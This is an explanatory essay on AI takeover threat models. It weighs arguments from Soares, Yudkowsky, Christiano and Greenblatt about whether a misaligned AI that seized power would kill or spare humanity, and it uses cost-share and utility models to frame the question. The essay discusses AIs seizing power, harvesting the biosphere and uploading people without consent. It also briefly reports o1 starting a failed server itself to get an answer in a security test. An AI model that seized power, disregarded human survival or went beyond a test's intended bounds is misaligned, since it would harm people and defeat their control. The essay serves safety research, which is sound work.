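# How a Negligible Cost Lets Weak Motives Decide Whether Humanity Survives an AI Takeover

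## What is being estimated, and why a low cost alone saves nobody

AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, take seriously the possibility that AIs more capable than people will one day seize power from humanity. They disagree about what would then happen to people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that everyone would die. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who work on making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend, think human survival is fairly likely but far from assured.

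Their reason is largely that keeping today's people alive would use only a minute share of the resources an AI could ever reach. An AI that ruled Earth could go on to collect the energy and matter of a vast number of other stars, so the share would be a billionth or less on the usual guesses. Call this the cost share, *c*. Even a weak motive would be enough, as long as the AI would give up a share of its resources larger than *c* to satisfy it. Such a motive could come from a slight kindness picked up in training, from some other power that offers the AI something in exchange for keeping humans alive, or from the AI's own doubt about which moral view is correct. If most AIs capable of taking over would have a motive of this kind, and if its aim is something people would recognise as staying alive, then most takeovers would leave many people living. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt both conditions.

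*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt's estimate for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, rather than acquiring it through payment or trade with humans in deals that the AIs largely kept. An AI is misaligned if it ends up going egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls it. This definition excludes a coup by a general who uses obedient AIs, as well as AIs that buy up the economy over decades and honour their contracts.

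An indifferent AI gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. A misaligned AI that takes power its developers never meant it to have might instead care about people a little, dislike them, or care about them in some warped way. The best-known argument that a takeover kills everyone covers only the indifferent case.

### Why an indifferent AI kills everyone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers why an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. His first reason is that living things store energy, which an AI could burn to carry out its plans slightly faster. He roughly estimates, from memory and without checking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A little extra speed early on could let the AI reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them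 out of reach.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest Earth's plants and animals for energy if they contain more than it takes to collect them. Space holds far more energy, but the AI could mine the asteroids and harvest the biosphere too. He expects it to harvest the Sun as well, which would be lethal by itself, because Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun in energy collectors (a structure known as a Dyson sphere). The AI might also want to prevent competition. People who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build a second, and killing them seems easier to Soares than policing them forever.

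Christiano, in a long reply under Soares's post, thinks Soares has the mechanism somewhat wrong. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible, along with the danger human rivals would pose to a very powerful AI. He finds it intuitively plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. Greenblatt similarly describes AIs rapidly building factories, power plants and spacecraft, which could boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for materials. The AIs might also simply kill people who got mildly in the way. But Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason of any kind to keep humans alive, every human would die.

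Let *w* be the share of its resources that an AI would be willing to give up to keep people alive, and *c* the share it would have to give up. In the simplest model of choice, the AI spares people when *w* is greater than *c*. Shrinking *c* from a millionth to a trillionth means that a much weaker motive is enough, but an indifferent AI has a *w* of exactly zero, so it would not spare people however small *c* became, as long as *c* stayed above zero.

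A year later, Yudkowsky (2024) made the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replying to some enthusiasts for fast AI development who had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He noted that Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. Arnault's being rich enough to give a stranger $77.18 is no reason to expect him to do it. Commenters objected that Arnault does give to charity, around $100 million by one count, and would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky had already granted that Arnault could spend the sum on anything he wanted to. His claim was that whether Arnault would spend it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little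 on the size of his fortune.

Yudkowsky also argues that if engineers knew how to make an AI that wanted humans alive, the Solar System would not need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. On Christiano's position, size could still matter because the AI might want humans alive only slightly. Abundance cannot replace a motive, but it can make a very weak one sufficient. Yudkowsky's post does not contradict this, since he was addressing people who relied on size alone.

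Comparative advantage does not guarantee that an AI would keep humans alive to trade with. Ricardo's law shows that trade can benefit a country even if it is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and four to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for each batch. Without trade, making thirty of each takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes thirty extra buns and swaps them for fifteen Sylvanian hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45. But this calculation only compares trade with isolation, and assumes that Freedonia cannot take Sylvania's land. For trade to give an AI a reason to keep humans alive, they would have to turn the sunlight they use into more of what the AI values than the AI could itself, which would be surprising. Comparative advantage did not protect horses when cars replaced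 them. Soares similarly argues that an AI that can rearrange matter well enough will rearrange people into something better to trade with.

The argument assumes, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, that at least one superintelligence wants as much energy as it can get. He replies to the possibility of an easygoing one that stops at a few gigawatts by saying that companies would find such a system disappointing and build another, and that training on ever harder problems breeds persistence. As evidence of persistence he cites o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, the server that o1 was trying to break into failed to start, so the model found a different flaw, launched the server itself and read off the answer. That is persistence at an assigned task, which is still far from wanting all the sunlight. He also argues more generally that an AI with a hundred messy goals probably has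 at least one that a little more energy would always serve. Greenblatt allows that AIs might not want to expand fast, but he thinks this helps only slightly. Where several AIs hold power, the ones that do want fast expansion will go ahead unless the others coordinate with them or fight them, and an unambitious AI could still kill people while doing something else.

Christiano accepts the conditional claim, and Soares remarked in the thread that he seemed to have "bought" it. But Christiano disputes that the AI would be wholly indifferent. Because sparing people would take so few resources, he argues, even tiny preferences about humans, friendly or hostile, will outweigh the incidental gain from their atoms, so anyone predicting the outcome should study those preferences. He considers death through sheer indifference possible but less likely than three other routes: AIs at war with one another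 that cannot risk the delay, weak AIs that kill in order to win, and AIs whose other preferences conflict with human survival. Soares said repeatedly that his post was not arguing that AIs will be indifferent. He does believe they will be, or nearly, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it. He kept the conditional form when he discussed his book on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), saying that if the AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

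### What counts as surviving

Two quantities are worth estimating, both assuming that a takeover has happened. The probability of extinction is the chance that every living human dies as a result. Expected fatalities are the average share of people who die, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The two can differ widely. If half of all possible takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, both are 50%. If every takeover kills exactly half of humanity, expected fatalities are still 50%, but the probability of extinction is zero. Christiano's 2023 guess was for the probability of billions of deaths, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate of extinction.

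Both quantities depend on what counts as dying, which is less obvious here than usual. Greenblatt points out that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as uploads, which are computer emulations of particular people. Preserving the Earth's environment takes more resources than preserving bodies, and preserving bodies takes more than running uploads. So a weaker motive is likely to lead to a stranger form of survival, and people are least likely to accept the forms that need the fewest resources as survival at all.

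People in a shelter on a ruined planet are alive by any definition, however badly they live. For uploads and alterations, Greenblatt goes by the person's own judgement. An upload doesn't count as death if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. Otherwise it does, even if the objection is to what happens after the upload. An alteration made without informed consent counts as death if the victim would consider it about as bad as dying or worse, or if it turns them into an extremely different person. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

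Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human in the universe within 300 years. It still counts as extinction if the AI later simulates human-like beings with no real descent from people now living. It does not count if humans make an informed choice to die out or to change themselves into something very inhuman.

The exemption for uploads does not cover scans that the AI stores and never runs, since Greenblatt has in mind brains that are both digitised and emulated. His definitions do not clearly settle how to count people whose scans are stored for a thousand years and then run. No human would be alive three centuries after the takeover, but these people would later come back.

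Soares is stricter about what counts as sparing humanity. In his replies to Christiano, he grants that an AI might save brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as humanity spared. He compares this to people preserving the natural world but removing the suffering of wild animals and changing the rest to their taste, which would leave something that resembles nature but isn't nature. He thinks every plausible continuation of humanity involves something he would squarely call death.

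The death toll depends heavily on what counts as survival. Suppose an AI painlessly scans all eight billion people without asking, lets their bodies perish with the biosphere, and runs the scans in a pleasant simulated world. Suppose also that three-quarters of them would accept the change after thinking it over (the figure is invented). Someone who ties survival to the living body would say that everyone died and humanity is extinct. By Greenblatt's definitions, a quarter died and humanity is not extinct. One commenter under Soares's post did not count it as killing if the AI froze everyone's brains and revived the people later. By that standard, the death toll here may well be zero.

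The same commenter also excluded cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and then allows human civilisation to end. Greenblatt's 300-year limit seems to include them, because if an AI treated people well but permitted no births, the last person would die within about 120 years, and the takeover would have caused the extinction.

From here on, sparing humans means leaving or keeping existing people alive after a takeover, in a state they would not consider death. This is close to Greenblatt's usage, and its advantage is that an AI cannot meet the standard just by keeping something human-shaped in existence.

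### Survival is not control

None of the parties treats a good chance of survival as a reason to be relaxed about takeover. Greenblatt writes that even without extinction, humans would be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be much worse. He thinks most people should act much the same whether expected fatalities are 25% or 90%, and he notes that some outcomes short of death could be as bad as death or worse. Christiano calls the probability of billions dead unacceptably high "whether it's 10% or 50% or 90%", and also cares whether humanity goes on to build a flourishing civilisation. Soares admits he has thought little about whether a few humans end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because he cares much more about the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach.

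Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2023 thread, gave a good reason to estimate survival anyway. He argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If near-certain death is false, announcing it misleads them on the point they care about, much as climate activists would mislead people by saying that one missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares replied that he did believe his warnings of death, and that on reflection people would find they care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

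### How the exchange developed

The idea that an AI might spare people for reasons other than affection is older than the current dispute. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces one version, in which the AI behaves well because it suspects it is in a simulation, to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The current dispute began in 2023, when Christiano replied at length to two of Soares's posts on the online forum LessWrong. It resumed in September 2024, when Yudkowsky's post on sunlight drew the complaint that he had refuted the weakest version of the case and had not addressed Christiano's arguments. Within about a week, Matolcsi published his proposal for trading with the AI, and Soares, Greenblatt and Shulman were among those who argued over it in 173 comments.

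In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their conclusion. Greenblatt's notes are from the same year. He first wrote them to explain to someone more optimistic why he expected more deaths, and he noted that they were also relevant to the book. He guessed that there was about a one-in-four chance of extinction and that, on average, half of all people would die. These are personal judgements, as are all the other probabilities in this debate.

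Anyone who wants to reach such a number, or to dispute one, has to work through the following steps.

1. Estimate *c*, the share of all the resources an AI could ever use that sparing humans would take.
2. Check whether a motive only slightly stronger than *c* would really change what the AI does, given that it might be impatient, in a race with other AIs, or careless about very small goals.
3. Judge how likely the AI is to be slightly kind, that is, to have a weak motive to help existing weaker beings get what they themselves want.
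4. Judge whether anyone else would pay the AI to spare humans. The payer might be aliens it meets later, or agents it can never communicate with, who would have to rely on acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return.
5. Judge whether moral uncertainty, the AI's not knowing which moral view is correct, would hold it back.
6. Check that the motive is about what humans want for themselves and would not be satisfied by some altered substitute for them.
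7. Combine the answers into a probability, and add the deaths that a weak motive could not prevent, such as those in the fight for power itself.

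## Estimating what sparing humans would cost

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI could get between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing humans. This fraction is the cost share *c*, because an AI that spares people gives up whatever it would have gained by killing them. The estimate depends on how long protecting people would delay the AI, which people can only guess, and on how fast galaxies move out of reach in the meantime, which cosmologists can estimate fairly well.

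### Why the main cost is delay

In the long run, supporting humanity would take almost none of the AI's resources. In the discussion under his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that giving humans an entire star, a few decades after the takeover, would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of those resources. That is about right, since the galaxies within reach hold somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Giving humans a single planet would use even less.

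The AI would lose more from delay, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A galaxy that a spacecraft could just reach by leaving today will be out of reach for one that leaves next year. A month's pause in the AI's industrial expansion on Earth would also delay every later step by a month, including the launch of every probe.

The pause need not be long. Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds industry at full speed until it can make shelters, then makes them and moves people in. It slows down only as much as it must to avoid killing those still outside, and afterwards it finishes the expansion and improves the shelters as it grows richer. Only the slowdown counts towards the cost. Greenblatt thinks it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses it would be closer to a month than a year, though he says this depends heavily on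 how fast AI-driven growth is.

Both men are guessing about an industrial process run by machines that do not exist. But the estimate holds even if their guesses are fairly far off, because so few galaxies become unreachable each year.

### From delay to cost share

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. On the standard cosmological model this is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Since the volume of a sphere goes with the cube of its radius, the share of the volume lost is about three times the share of the radius lost. For a delay of *d* years,

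*c* ≈ 3*d* / 16.5 billion.

One year gives about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. He puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. The table uses his rounded figures, which are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to matter here.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | less than a hundredth of one |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | a quarter of one |
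| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |

Christiano's range fits this well. A five-year delay would lose a billionth, and a delay of a little under two days would lose a trillionth. His preferred delay, between a month and a year, falls inside that range. Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth" also holds, even for a full year, which he considers an unlikely upper end.

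Christiano says that on the views associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where AI goes from modest to overwhelming very suddenly, the delay would be hours or days. He finds those views implausible. If they are right, though, *c* falls to a trillionth or less, so the people most confident that everyone would die are committed to the smallest estimate of what the AI would give up by sparing humans. Their position is still consistent, because their argument is about whether the AI has any motive to give up even that much.

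The speed of the spacecraft makes little difference to the share of galaxies lost with each year of delay. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, but their limit also shrinks a tenth as fast, so the proportion lost each year is the same. Ord finds this holds from about 2% of light speed up to light speed. Below about 0.2%, a ship could not escape the Milky Way, so delay would not lose the AI any distant galaxies. The number of reachable galaxies matters just as little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, puts it at about 4 billion, a fifth of Ord's number. A year's delay would then lose less than one galaxy, but about the same share.

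The calculation depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord calls the evidence for this substantial but says the matter isn't settled. Without acceleration, his limits might not apply, and delay would probably mean losing less.

The AI may also lose less from delay than the table shows if it can use the time. Ord points out that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year if waiting improved the speed of its ships, or its chance of a successful launch, by even one part in five billion. An AI that kept designing better probes while it moved people into shelters might lose nothing.

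The same reasoning can also raise the estimate. If leaving humans alive added a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would later lose everything, its expected loss would equal that of a five-year delay. Christiano says that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans. Another participant in the thread added that several superintelligent guards per person would not use much compared with what a human body uses anyway. Guarding people therefore seems to take few resources, but the remaining risk might be the larger part of *c*, because a chance much less than one in a billion could still be more than one in 60 billion, the equivalent of a month's delay. The chance of losing everything may be far lower than the chance of serious inconvenience, but nobody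 in the exchange tries to estimate it.

These estimates measure what AIs as a group would lose from the delay. If several AIs are racing one another, one of them can lose far more from a delay of a few days than the group does.

### Intact Earth, shelters and uploads

The price depends on what the AI is trying to keep, with an intact Earth the dearest option, then shelters, then uploads.

An AI that leaves Earth intact has to do more of its early building elsewhere. One commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought this could matter a lot, because starting from the Moon and then Mercury would involve delays that are harder to avoid than the time spent moving people into shelters. Greenblatt replied that the delay should be less than three years, and probably less than one. At Ord's rate, a delay of that length loses at most about 0.6 billionths, and probably less than 0.2 billionths.

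Keeping Earth intact would use some further resources, all in small amounts, for instance to protect it from excess heat. In Yudkowsky's sunlight argument, an AI leaves a hole in its shell of solar collectors so that light can reach Earth. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* noted that the collectors would also give off infrared, which would reach Earth on top of its normal sunlight. The AI would have to direct the infrared away or put up a shield, which the commenter did not expect to take many more resources.

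An AI that spared the biosphere would also give up the energy stored in it, which Soares expects an indifferent AI to burn. He roughly estimates that an AI already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would make up for this loss in about ten days, which is worth one part in 180 billion. An AI with few collectors would need longer. An AI could also burn the biosphere and keep people in shelters.

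The resources needed also depend on which creatures the AI protects. One commenter observed that if the AI cares about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans, protecting them all would take much more, since the AI would have to keep whole ecosystems going. Greenblatt replied that it seemed natural for an AI to care more about what humans want. The commenter answered that including other animals at all would require far more resources because there are so many of them.

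For people in shelters, the loss is the same as for the short pause described above, or one part in 60 billion if the pause lasts a month.

Greenblatt suggests in his notes that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or possibly less. This is roughly a thousandth of his upper bound for protecting people's bodies, and a commenter was surprised that the gap was so small. The commenter was comparing the resources needed to sustain living humans for generations with those needed to store people without running them unless somebody offered to trade for them.

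Greenblatt's reply suggests that the gap between shelters and uploads may be much less than a thousandfold. Upkeep is negligible, so nearly all of the AI's loss under either option comes from the initial delay, while it rounds people up and then houses or scans them. He thought the two delays "seem comparable", with shelters requiring somewhat more at the start.

This is hard to reconcile with the trillionth in his notes, which at Ord's rate allows a delay of less than two days. If sheltering everyone takes a month and scanning everyone takes three weeks, the losses are practically the same, at one part in 60 billion and one part in 87 billion. For the AI to lose far less by uploading people, it would need to scan eight billion of them with almost no delay, perhaps by sending small machines to them wherever they are. It might manage that, but the reply looks better reasoned than the original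 figure, because collecting people is probably a large part of the work in both cases.

Running the uploads takes almost no additional resources. A commenter pointed out that keeping them paused would use even less, but Greenblatt thought that running some uses so little that an AI with any motive to run them would do it.

If sheltering humans would take about as many resources as uploading them, an AI willing to spend the resources on uploads would usually be willing to spend them on shelters too. This matters to anyone who would count being scanned as death.

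### A billionth can be several galaxies

A one-in-a-billion share is large in absolute terms. It amounts to 20 galaxies on Ord's count of 20 billion, or four on the smaller count of 4 billion. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if the galaxy is like ours. One of Greenblatt's critics objects that a whole galaxy is enormously useful in absolute terms, however small a part of the total it may be. The commenter who raised the Moon and Mercury similarly accepted that the fraction was small but considered the loss very large.

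Another commenter made the point with computing power. They allowed each person 100 times their body weight in matter, about eight tonnes, and roughly estimated the most computation an AI could get from it. Keeping one human alive for one second would then forgo about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equated with three billion years of work by every computer now in existence. They concluded that biological humans have no chance.

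The arithmetic is correct, but the figure sounds large because it is compared with present-day computers. Eight tonnes for each of eight billion people comes to about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms, or roughly three parts in 10¹⁷ of the matter an AI would have available for computing if it could use even one star the size of the Sun.

The loss can be correctly described as either a share or an absolute amount. Which one matters depends on the AI's goals. An AI that reserves a fixed fraction of its resources for small causes will accept the loss, while one that compares each galaxy with its best alternative use may not.

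### Two mistakes in pricing

The figure people quote most often is Yudkowsky's 4.5 parts in ten billion, the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. An AI that owned one star would continuously give up that share of its energy by leaving Earth intact. The figure leaves out the delay and all the other stars. A commenter on his post said that counting the rest of the reachable universe makes the fraction smaller by "a factor of 10^20 or something". Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and that of all the reachable galaxies at 4 × 10⁴⁶, which gives the same factor. Earth's sunlight is then about five parts in 10³⁰ of the total.

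The mistake is easy to miss because the AI would also lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion by waiting two and a quarter years. The match is a coincidence, and the two losses depend on different things. Building shelters faster would reduce the loss from delay but would not change the sunlight share. If the AI could never leave the Solar System, the sunlight share would be the right measure of its ongoing loss, but the sunlight it failed to collect while it waited would still have to be added. The Sun has about five billion years left to burn, so the AI would again lose roughly one part in five billion for each year it waited.

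If the question is whether people survive, the estimate should also cover only what it takes to keep them alive, not what it takes to protect Earth. Yudkowsky's own figure of 800 gigawatts for running eight billion human bodies is only about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet, though growing food would take a good deal more. The difference in delay is smaller but still matters. Suppose an AI is willing to give up one part in ten billion of its resources, which by Ord's rate is equivalent to a six-month delay. It would accept a one-month delay to get people into shelters, but not a one-year delay to leave Earth intact.

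## Checking whether a weak motive would change the AI's choice

To decide whether to spare people, an AI would have to compare the value it places on their survival with the loss to its other goals. Let *R* be all the resources it could ever reach, and let *c* be the cost share, which Christiano and Greenblatt put at a billionth or less. Let *u*(*r*) be the value the AI gets from spending resources *r* on everything else it wants, and let *k* be the value it places on sparing humans. It spares them when

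*k* > *u*(*R*) − *u*(*R*(1 − *c*)).

The right-hand side is the loss to the other goals. This loss depends on both *c* and how much an AI that already has immense resources gains from having slightly more, so a tiny *c* does not guarantee a tiny loss. People who agree about *c* can still disagree completely about that gain.

### Two AIs facing the same cost share

If an AI could reach 10 billion galaxies and sparing people took one ten-billionth of them, the AI would give up one galaxy to spare people.

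If *u* is linear, the last galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the first. The right-hand side is the value of one galaxy, so the AI spares people only if it prefers their survival to having another hundred billion stars to use as it likes. An AI that wanted paperclips would have to prefer eight billion living people to a galaxy of paperclips, which few would call a weak motive.

If *u* is logarithmic, each doubling of the AI's resources adds the same amount of value. The right-hand side becomes ln(*R*) − ln(*R*(1 − *c*)), which simplifies to −ln(1 − *c*). When *c* is this small, that is almost exactly *c*. Because *R* cancels, the motive *k* has to exceed only about 10⁻¹⁰ whether the AI can reach one galaxy or ten billion. A doubling of resources is worth about 0.69, so the AI spares people if their survival matters to it more than about one seven-billionth as much as doubling its resources.

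The two thresholds are closer than they look, because one galaxy is also a ten-billionth of the linear AI's total. They diverge when the AI gets richer but the motive does not grow. Suppose one woman will pay up to $50 to rescue a stray dog, another will pay up to a thousandth of her wealth, and the rescue always costs a ten-thousandth of the rescuer's wealth. If each woman has $100,000, the rescue costs $10 and both pay, but if each has $100 million, it costs $10,000 and only the second pays.

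An AI that spared people would be delayed, and so would lose roughly a fixed share of the universe it could reach, not a fixed number of galaxies. If sparing people took a fixed quantity instead, such as one star, a motive of fixed strength could be enough to make the AI spare them, however much it controlled.

The rule sets the largest share an AI would give up, which is the *w* in the simple comparison of *w* with *c*. For the linear AI, *w* is *k*/*R*, so it falls tenfold whenever the AI's reach grows tenfold. For the logarithmic AI, it is about *k* regardless of reach. An AI whose value grows with the square root of resources falls in between. In the example, it loses about five millionths of the value of its first galaxy, which is much easier to outweigh than the value of a whole galaxy.

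Mixed goals are more dangerous for humans than they first appear. Take an AI of the kind Yudkowsky expects, with one open-ended goal among many messy ones. Suppose its value for resources is ln(*r*) + *r*/1,000,000, with *r* in galaxies. At one galaxy the linear part is negligible. At ten billion galaxies it contributes 10,000 to the total and the logarithm only 23. The linear part also raises the threshold for *k* from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁶, so a motive to spare people must be about ten thousand times stronger to change the AI's choice.

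All this assumes that the AI adds up how well each option serves its goals and picks the option with the highest total. It might instead divide its resources among its goals, as a coalition government divides a budget among parties. Then a part that cared about humans and controlled a billionth of the resources could use its share to keep them alive, even if every other part valued resources linearly.

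### The dispute about peaches and apples

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called it a fallacy to assume that someone who cares slightly about a thing will spend a small share of their resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents does not spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples; he buys only peaches. With a modest taste for variety, he might rotate among his five favourite fruits, but if apples ranked tenth he would still never buy one. Greenblatt treats the failure of small motives as an exception, whereas the commenter thought they fail by default, unless the AI also has something like steeply diminishing returns on its other goals or a drive for variety.

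Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither. By slight caring he means caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference. He agrees that an AI might well prefer a universe with humans to the same universe without them, and still find that preference outweighed by the galaxies it would have to give up. He has in mind an AI that accepts small losses in the decisions it actually faces, and that would still set aside its billionth after learning how much a billionth could do.

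He also concedes that some minds could not care in this way. An AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans just because they were already using the atoms, and it would also kill aliens for their planets. But he argues that people are not like this. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

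The reply clarifies the wording, but it leaves open how many of the AIs that care about humans at all care in the way Greenblatt defines. On his definition, a motive of a billionth passes the test whenever *c* is below a billionth, because the definition already includes the willingness to give up that share of resources. Another commenter made the same complaint. An AI may well care a little on average, and the small amount of resources needed to spare people supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the chance of an AI caring in Greenblatt's sense is above one half.

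The definition also lets a motive count as "weak" when it is strong in absolute terms. For an AI that can reach ten billion galaxies, a billionth of them comes to about 125 stars for every person alive. A linear AI with a motive of that size would value people very highly, except in comparison with its total resources.

The evidence that minds judge a sacrifice by its share of their resources comes from humans. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than this on many minor ends, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Bernard Arnault's roughly $100 million in gifts is about 0.06% of his fortune, over a million times the share he refuses to give in Yudkowsky's analogy. These cases show that people give small shares to odd causes at human levels of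 wealth, but they show much less about whether someone a trillion times richer would give the same share. The galaxy example is at the right scale, but it is a thought experiment, and the people in it may be refusing because killing is wrong and not because a billionth is so little to give up. An AI with a similar aversion to killing would spare people too, but its motive would then be strong.

One critic in the thread accepted that humans behave like this but denied that it is evidence about a superintelligence. People are scope-insensitive, often valuing saving a thousand of something hardly more than saving ten. The critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect this of an advanced mind, because a mind that was scope-insensitive about everything would lose many of its general capabilities. The commenter with the peaches partly agreed, saying that caring by share describes many humans,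 and minds that work like parliaments, but fits poorly with a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful behaviour.

The argument from capability is weaker than it sounds, because an AI can track quantities accurately in its work and still have diminishing returns in what it finally wants. A gambler who maximises the logarithm of her wealth values each extra dollar less than the last, yet her strategy makes her money grow fastest in the long run. Greenblatt's own answer was more cautious, denying only that linear goals are a foregone conclusion. He thinks it plausible that a superintelligence would have preferences that are not fully linear, or that concern more than the final arrangement of matter, and he adds that such preferences "might be very inhuman".

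A weak motive might also lose its influence when an AI reasons about its own goals. One participant noted that today's language models seem to have a spread of motivations, including kindness, but gave roughly even odds that such reasoning leads an AI to effectively maximise whichever motivation is strongest. This could happen because a mind under pressure to be stable might settle on one motivation instead of balancing several. If so, the slight kindness of an early model would be a poor guide to how its successors would behave.

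In the peach commenter's second model, an AI decides what to put in place of each galaxy, and the probability of each option rises exponentially with how much the AI values it. Suppose it chooses a preserved Earth one time in a billion. Over ten billion galaxies, a one-step choice yields about ten Earths. If the AI has to make the same unlikely choice twice, independently, the expected number drops to one hundred-millionth, because a plan with more steps gives it more chances to switch to something it likes better. This result depends heavily on the choices being independent, and a competent planner would not reopen each decision at random. Still, the model is a good reason to distrust what an AI says when someone quickly asks it whether it would spare humanity.

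A more informative test would give an AI system budgets of very different sizes and measure how much it sets aside for a minor cause each time. If the amount grew with the budget, that would be evidence that the system cares about the share a cause receives, while a fixed amount would be evidence against this. Even a clear result would have to be extrapolated from budgets that people can provide to resources on the scale of galaxies.

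### Many causes with an equal claim

If the AI does give small shares to small causes, humanity still has to be among the causes it picks. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault threw $77 at random things until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to fund any particular one. His money would run out after about 2.2 billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and dealt with philanthropy directly, saying that Gates gives away a lot of money, but for his own purposes and not to you.

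Someone replied that Arnault refuses because he cannot give $77 to everybody, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. Others answered that Earth is only one of many possible claimants. Other species and every earlier generation of AI models might have as good a claim, and the AI could find some of those models more deserving.

How much other causes matter depends on how the AI budgets. Suppose its utility is logarithmic in resources, it judges each cause separately, and other causes have already taken a fraction *g* of its resources. The threshold for sparing humans then rises from *c* to about *c*/(1 − *g*). If *c* is one ten-billionth, it would take five billion other causes, each using as many resources as sparing humanity, to use half the total and double the threshold. A motive well above the original threshold would still be strong enough to spare humans.

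Now suppose the AI reserves a total of one billionth for all its minor causes. At the same *c*, that is enough for ten of them. Humanity then has to rank in the top ten, and a motive that would have been strong enough on its own may get nothing. So an estimate that an AI would "spend a billionth on this sort of thing" means little until it is clear whether the billionth is for humans alone or for the whole category.

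A linear AI puts each block of resources to the best use available, so a single better use is enough to exclude humans. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes described an AI that would save people if all else were equal but has something it would rather do with one spare solar system. Another described a choice between galaxies of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) plus a solar system with humans in it, and the same galaxies plus one more solar system of computronium. The commenter thought most AIs would prefer to add humans to an otherwise identical world, but here keeping the humans means giving up a solar system of computronium.

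Humanity has some advantages over a cause drawn at random. People already exist, so they would be asking to keep something rather than to receive a gift. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought this made the request easier to grant, since it implies no duty to hand out random sums to everyone. Any AI that starts an industrial expansion on Earth must also do something about the people there, whereas it need never consider gold obelisks. Being considered at all is a large advantage over the trillions of options the AI never examines. But the AI could still prefer a close substitute. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares remarked that an AI could easily avoid giving even a trillionth of its resources to a cause if a similar but slightly better option were available.

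### Weak motives against people

Christiano noted that a tiny preference for people's deaths can decide whether they survive, just as a tiny preference for their survival can. So *k* in the rule has to be the value the AI places on people being alive minus any value it places on their being dead or changed beyond recognition. As *c* shrinks towards zero, whether people survive comes to depend on whether *k* is positive or negative.

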